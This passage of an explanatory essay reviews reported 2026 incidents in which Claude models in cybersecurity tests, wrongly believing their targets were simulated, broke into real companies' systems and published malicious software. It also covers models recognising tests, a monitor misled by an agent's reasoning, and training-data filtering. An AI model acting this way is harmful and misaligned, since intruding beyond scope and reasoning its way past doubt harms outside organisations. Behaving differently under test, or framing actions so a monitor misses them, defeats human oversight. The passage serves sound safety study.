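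The proofs are most relevant to excluding technical knowledge that follows from other things a model knows. For example, a developer might remove every description of a weakness in a piece of security software but leave the model able to read the program. A model that can prove long-standing conjectures may well rediscover the weakness if it has a reason to look. But reasoning alone can't reveal a random password or the result of an undescribed experiment. The model would need access to the password file or a laboratory, which its developers may be able to withhold.

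## Deployed models kept uninformed or misinformed about their situation

Developers can withhold a password from a model, but they have less control over what it concludes about its own situation, such as whether it is being tested and whether its actions affect real people. In 2025 and 2026, developers often left models uninformed about their situation, and in a few cases accidentally misinformed them. Nobody designed these cases as experiments on exclusion, so they rarely include a group of correctly informed models for comparison.

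### A false statement that there was no internet

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

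In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the error. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. On August 31, it added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew the July explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because that explanation had relied on what the models said they believed.

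Only two of the four models had described the internet as simulated. Anthropic tried to find out what would have stopped three of the four by cutting off the record of each incident partway, editing it, and letting the model continue.

| Model | What it concluded about its targets | Edit that reliably stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet |
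| Internal research model | They were in a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Not tested |

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's live database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was happening in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

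Mythos 5 could reasonably have doubted at first that it was on the real internet. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments and suspects that this makes them assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If 999 in 1,000 of a model's past environments were simulated, a clue 100 times more likely to appear on the real internet than in a simulation would raise the probability that the internet is real to only 9%. But a second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 91%, and Mythos 5 saw many clues over a very long run.

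Mythos 5's stated beliefs also moved in the wrong direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was near zero. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior would have started out sure it was in a simulation and become less sure.

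The edited records suggest that doubt alone wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5. When it was about to commit itself, stronger signs of a real system made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only the plain statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

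In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new. Such a change could reverse a decision to stop. Suppose success has a value of 10 and harming a real system has a value of −500. At 5%, carrying on has an expected value of $10 - 0.05 \times 500 = -15$, so a careful agent would stop. At 1.5%, the expected value is $+2.5$. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated to certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

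The internal research model did more to find out the truth. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the record from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When it was given a way to abandon the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of finding that its original target had gone.

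Claude Opus 4.7 was not mistaken about the internet. It described the company it was attacking as real, but because the company's name matched that of its fictional target, it assumed that the organisers of the exercise had arranged for the company to take part. Additional evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the model's rate of interaction with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading.

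### What the false belief did, and what it didn't do

A robot that believes its stop button doesn't work has no reason to disable it. A false belief of the same general kind made Mythos 5 and the research model more dangerous, because believing that nothing was real removed a reason to be careful. The effects differ because the beliefs make different things irrelevant to the agent. A designer might tell an agent that its surroundings are simulated so that it won't try to influence the outside world, but if the agent is ever wrong about where it is, it may treat real people as if they were simulated. Agents that deliberately disregard part of their influence carry a similar risk.

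Anthropic concluded that the false statement doesn't excuse the models. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it continues a task despite possible harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

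Whether a badly founded belief is an alignment failure is debatable. A commenter on *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* uses the phrase "mistake-class alignment failure" for a failure caused mainly by a lack of capability. Mythos 5 doesn't fit that description well, because fresh copies of the model read most of the evidence correctly. On the other hand, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words detected signs of "this is real" in 19% of the steps where the model wrote about a simulation, but these tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

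Training seems to have contributed. Anthropic had deliberately made some training tasks impossible and rewarded models for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

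A model's false belief about its situation can also mislead the system monitoring it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because references to a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Splitting a system into an agent with restricted beliefs and a guardrail with full ones would therefore help less if the guardrail relied on the agent's account of where it was.

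In a separate case, harm occurred without a configuration error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

This evidence falls well short of an experiment on false beliefs. The four incidents involved different models and tasks, and nobody ran the same tests with a true description of the internet connection. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The edited replays come closer because they change one thing at a time, but most begin after the model has already started doing something bad, and Mythos 5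 tended to continue whatever it was doing. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three steps had passed since.

### Models that work out they are in a test

The models in these incidents mistook reality for a simulation. Testers more often worry that a model will realize it is being tested. They usually don't tell it that a scenario is a test, because they want to see what it would do in a real situation.

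Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in 2025, showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of cases by challenging the testers or refusing to answer. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, it would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test. When a tester pressed it to agree with political opinions, it replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, noted that this awareness could affect the model's safety as well as its performance.

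OpenAI's models also reason about being graded or tested. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 reasoned about how a task would be graded in 48% of samples, and specifically recognised a test of its alignment in 14%. Forkast gives Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. These percentages don't form a trend, because the tests and definitions differed. A model may also reason about a grader without recognising a test, since it may expect real work to be graded too.

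Comparisons between closely related models are more informative. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and expects later versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course.

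Counting what models write can miss awareness that they don't put into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how a model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model that writes down less of its reasoning could score lower on both without being less aware.

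This is some of the best evidence from real systems that a capable learner fills gaps in its knowledge. A model can still infer a sentence withheld from its prompt from the rest of the scenario. One clue Anthropic mentions is that the "people" in its simulated tests are language models and sometimes write like them. But this gap is easy to fill because the models have read plenty about AI testing. They have to recognise a situation, whereas a model trained on filtered data might have to come up with an idea it has never met.

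### What a recognised test can still show

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, it will misbehave in 12% of all tests. A successor that behaves identically in real situations but recognises 95% of tests will misbehave in only 1%. The successor will look far safer, although only its ability to recognise tests has changed. Testers could examine only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but that helps only if the model usually voices its suspicions.

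Models' awareness of being evaluated has already complicated real results. OpenAI hid a forbidden shortcut in some difficult security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it most of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, but Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of its attempts. A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the model's card to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI accepts in a separate post that evaluation awareness has already influenced alignment test results. According to Ivanov, Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness as a reason it could not assess the model properly.

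Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they noticed the test.

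Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had written, correctly this time, that the environment was fake, so the test may overstate how much harm they would do in reality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, behaved better once it suspected a test. The difference may arise because a model that thinks a situation isn't real can conclude either that it is being judged or that nobody can get hurt, depending on the setting. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside tests.

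More realistic tests should help. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of its coding agent, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks that began as real work probably contain fewer clues that they are tests than invented ones do, but the run was still a simulation.

### Knowledge filtered out of released models

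Developers have also kept dangerous technical knowledge out of some models they release. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for anyone to download in August 2025. According to its documentation, OpenAI reused filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. OpenAI also retrained the larger model as an attacker might, making it as dangerous as the company could, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's "High" level of biological risk.

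That result is reassuring about the finished model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the model might have fallen short without it. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have needed an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used in their much smaller filtering experiments.

Filtering training data is appealing for a downloadable model because its developer can't monitor it or switch it off once it's released. Developers have other safeguards for models that run on their own computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes the company's data filtering in one general sentence, and the only purpose it names is reducing personal information. The model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI has clearly not kept it ignorant of computer security.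 OpenAI relies instead on training the model to refuse harmful requests and on monitoring what it does.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to computer security. It releases its models with classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic had turned such safeguards off for the tests, as is standard when measuring what a model can do, and the models still had all the knowledge they needed.
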